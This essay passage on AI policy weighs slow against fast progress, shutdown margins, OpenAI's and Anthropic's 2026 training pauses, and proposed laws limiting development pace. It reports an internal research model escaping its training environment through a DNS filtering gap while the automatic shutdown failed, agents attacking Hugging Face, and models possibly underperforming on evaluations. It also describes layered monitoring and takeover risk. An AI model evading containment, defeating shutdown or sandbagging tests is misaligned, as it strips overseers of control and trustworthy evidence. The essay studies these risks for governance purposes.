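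| AI products give bad advice or make faulty decisions | The number of people and organisations relying on them | If developers correct faults before use spreads much further |
| Staff take too long to approve a shutdown | The speed of the agents and the company's procedures | If the company changes its procedures before agents get much faster |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption leaves time to correct faults. Their argument is strongest for bad advice and faulty decisions. A hospital that takes three years to introduce an AI system has time to learn from hospitals that introduced it earlier. But slow adoption has no effect on a model that an AI company is testing on its own computers, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

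Lessons about slow shutdowns can still apply after the model changes, but a 20-minute shutdown procedure may be fast enough for one agent and too slow for the next.

### What each assumption recommends

If progress is slow, developers should put most of their effort into incident reporting, common standards and staged release. These methods improve as evidence accumulates, and they reveal dangers nobody has imagined. They also take a long time to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022 and, four years later, still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If companies replaced their models every ten years, they could wait for such a definition.

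Standards also need tests that last. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says that models get close to the maximum score on most tests within months, and that very good tests last perhaps a year or two. A standards body that takes two years to agree on a test may therefore choose one that no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

If progress is fast, developers need to do more before training begins. They should search for hazards, leave wide safety margins, and decide which results would stop the training run. If they cannot do this, they should slow down.

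The coding agent in the earlier safety case shows how wide a margin may have to be. The agent needed 40 minutes to do serious harm, and staff could stop it within 15. If new versions halved the time the agent needs every three months, the margin would disappear in a little over four months. If the halving took eight months, the margin would last about eleven. To maintain a margin for a full year at the faster rate, the company would have to be able to stop the agent within two and a half minutes, which would probably require an automatic shutdown.

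Conditions are easier to enforce if a company sets them before training. For example, it could decide that it will not start a run if the automatic shutdown fails in a drill. Once the company has spent a large sum on a run, its managers have a strong reason to decide that a worrying result is acceptable. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they came to accept damage to the Shuttle's O-rings.

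Fast progress makes analysis more necessary but also makes it go out of date sooner. A list of what one model can do may be wrong about its successor. Analysis of permissions, network connections and who can halt a run should last longer, because these belong to the company's systems and not to a particular model. Analysts with only three months would do well to start with these.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

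A developer that wrongly expects slow progress will keep correcting models it has already retired, while a stronger model may have the same fault. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If his judgement is even roughly right, a reporting law that takes four years to define an incident will come far too late.

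A developer who expects fast progress and is wrong gives up benefits and money for little extra safety. People can also die because of the delay, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The developer may also guard against the wrong danger, as Wildavsky warned, by spending heavily on hazards that never appear and neglecting common harms that incident reports would have revealed.

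For the worst hazards, the two mistakes are not equally serious, because people can recover more easily from a delay of a few months than from a permanent loss of control. But this justifies a particular delay only if people use the time to reduce the risk, since otherwise they face the same danger a few months later.

Some precautions are only a small burden if AI progress turns out to be slow. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests making companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If models became twice as useful for research every three months, a nine-month-old model would be only an eighth as useful as the newest. If the doubling took two years, the old model would still be about three-quarters as useful. The rule would therefore slow companies a lot only if AI were speeding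 up research, so people who disagree about the pace could all accept it.

### Whether gradual progress helps

Slowing down is less valuable if the final danger has no precedent. Byrnes argues that a series of safe steps can still end in a distribution shift, to conditions that none of the steps resembled. If so, a developer who takes ten years over those steps may be no better prepared than one who takes two.

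Amodei replies that developers can learn a great deal about later models from current ones. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

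Events in 2026 give this reply some support. Anthropic found the same two faults in several of its incidents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed developers how a large group of AIs might coordinate. Developers could not have studied that behaviour in a chatbot that answered one question at a time.

But Amodei's comparison with bacteria also supports Byrnes's argument. It implies that models changed in kind between 2023 and 2026, so they could again. Today's models might be as similar to the first models capable of seizing power as one adult is to another, or only as similar as a mouse is to a person. Experiments on mice are useful in medicine, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

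If models resemble dangerous ones more closely as they approach the dangerous level, extra time is most valuable shortly before they reach it. AI Futures Project argues that a fixed limit on the share of computing power companies use for research would mostly delay progress while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when models are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research.

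Gradual progress helps with faults that carry over from model to model, and it gives people more time to discover new ones. But if the worst fault appears only when an AI has a real chance to take control, gradual progress cannot replace the understanding that Byrnes asks for.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI tried to gain time in August 2026. After the breach of Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On August 7 it determined that its Astra model might have reached its safety framework's critical threshold for cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of such concerns.

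OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for better evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

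The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitored, and said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal review of the breach was still unfinished at that time, so the company was correcting faults before it had published a full account of them. That was reasonable with models changing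 this quickly, because waiting would have left known weaknesses in place.

A month later, on September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

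The incident suggests that OpenAI had become better at detecting trouble than at stopping it. The alarm came quickly, but the delay after it was about five times as long as the 30 minutes in the August rules. A realistic drill, from the alert to the end of the run, might have exposed the faulty shutdown.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It decided to start a new training run with better alignment methods rather than continue training the model that had escaped. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after tightening security and cutting frontier training off from the internet.

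On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Eleven days had given the company time to correct the faults it knew about, but not to find all the others. The new findings do not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since testers nearly always find something in a large computer system, and the company was running its own search for weaknesses.

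Anthropic also changed its position on whether it needed to pause, in less than three weeks. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2 it had paused some of its training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

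Outsiders could do little to check the reasons for these pauses. Liu reports that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. None of this shows that its safety concerns were insincere, and the escape on September 20 was a good reason to stop. But a company that wants credit for a pause should let someone else verify what it has stopped and what it has corrected.

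### Proposals to limit the pace

A pause by one company lasts only as long as that company chooses. Several proposals would slow the whole industry by law.

AI Futures Project sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A second would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Publication would discourage a company from disguising ordinary research as safety work, because its competitors would get the results too. The third option is the nine-month waiting period.

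The fourth is a limit on each company's risk, which independent assessors would estimate in advance. The group prefers this in principle because it would let a company with good evidence of safety move faster. In its example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. The group calls even the lower risk enormously high by the FAA's standards. It also accepts that companies would press the assessors to report low figures, and that nobody has yet shown that assessors can estimate such risks accurately.

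Members of Congress have included limits on the pace of AI progress in the draft SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with required safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The bill therefore combines tools suited to slow progress with tools suited to fast progress.

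According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft goes further. It would let CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit what they put into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

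The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At a rate of one new model every three months, six models would come out in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The emergency power reduces the problem, but someone would have to recognise the emergency in time to use it.

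A California bill, SB 27, would start sooner, in April 2027. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They hope it might gain about a year, but call that quite optimistic.

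They also describe serious weaknesses in the bill. It does not yet specify the limit on computing power or the length of the wait. Both rules exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, so a company could do its research with smaller models, which are improving quickly. Independent checks on how companies use their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect. The forecasters' median dates for a superhuman AI researcher all fall in 2027, the earliest in May, so they fear the bill would do too little and come too late.

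### The objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Liu reports that some OpenAI shareholders were already disappointed by its growth at the time of the August pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint pause with rival companies in September, but Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult.

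Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the commercial objection to slowing down, if the government could enforce it.

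A domestic slowdown would not remove international competition. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead over China in computing power and should not waste it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

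AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. The size of the lead also matters, because a country a year ahead can spend three months on safety and remain ahead, while one a month ahead cannot.

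A limit on the growth of capabilities also requires a way to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that no agreed methods exist for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A company under such a limit would have a reason to make its models look weaker than they are. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they also restrict harmless research.

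Governments may be too slow to keep up with AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This objection applies to incident reporting as well as to limits on the pace of AI development. It is a reason to prefer powers that a regulator can use at short notice over detailed rules that the legislature must keep rewriting.

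### What would settle the question

People could settle part of the disagreement by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies disclose how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can study the trend. SB 27 would require the largest developers to publish their models' capabilities, their use of computing power, and employee surveys on how much AI helps them. Surveys alone would be weak evidence, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves. Auditors could compare them with controlled trials in which some teams work without the newest models.

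Companies could also publish how long they take to learn from each serious incident, giving the dates when it happened, when someone noticed it, and when an independent tester confirmed the correction. Supporters of staged release would have a strong case if most corrections came well before the next substantially different model, but not if discovery alone usually took four months, as it did with the visa applications.

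The dispute about whether models resemble their successors is also partly testable. Before training a new model, researchers could use the current one to predict the new model's faults, how often they will appear and which corrections will still work. Accurate predictions across several large improvements would support Amodei. If the predictions failed whenever models gained an important new ability, Byrnes would have the better argument, and developers would have much less reason to trust what they had learned from the previous model.

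Such a test would still not cover the first model with a real opportunity to take control, because researchers can give earlier models only simulated opportunities, which the models might recognise as simulated.
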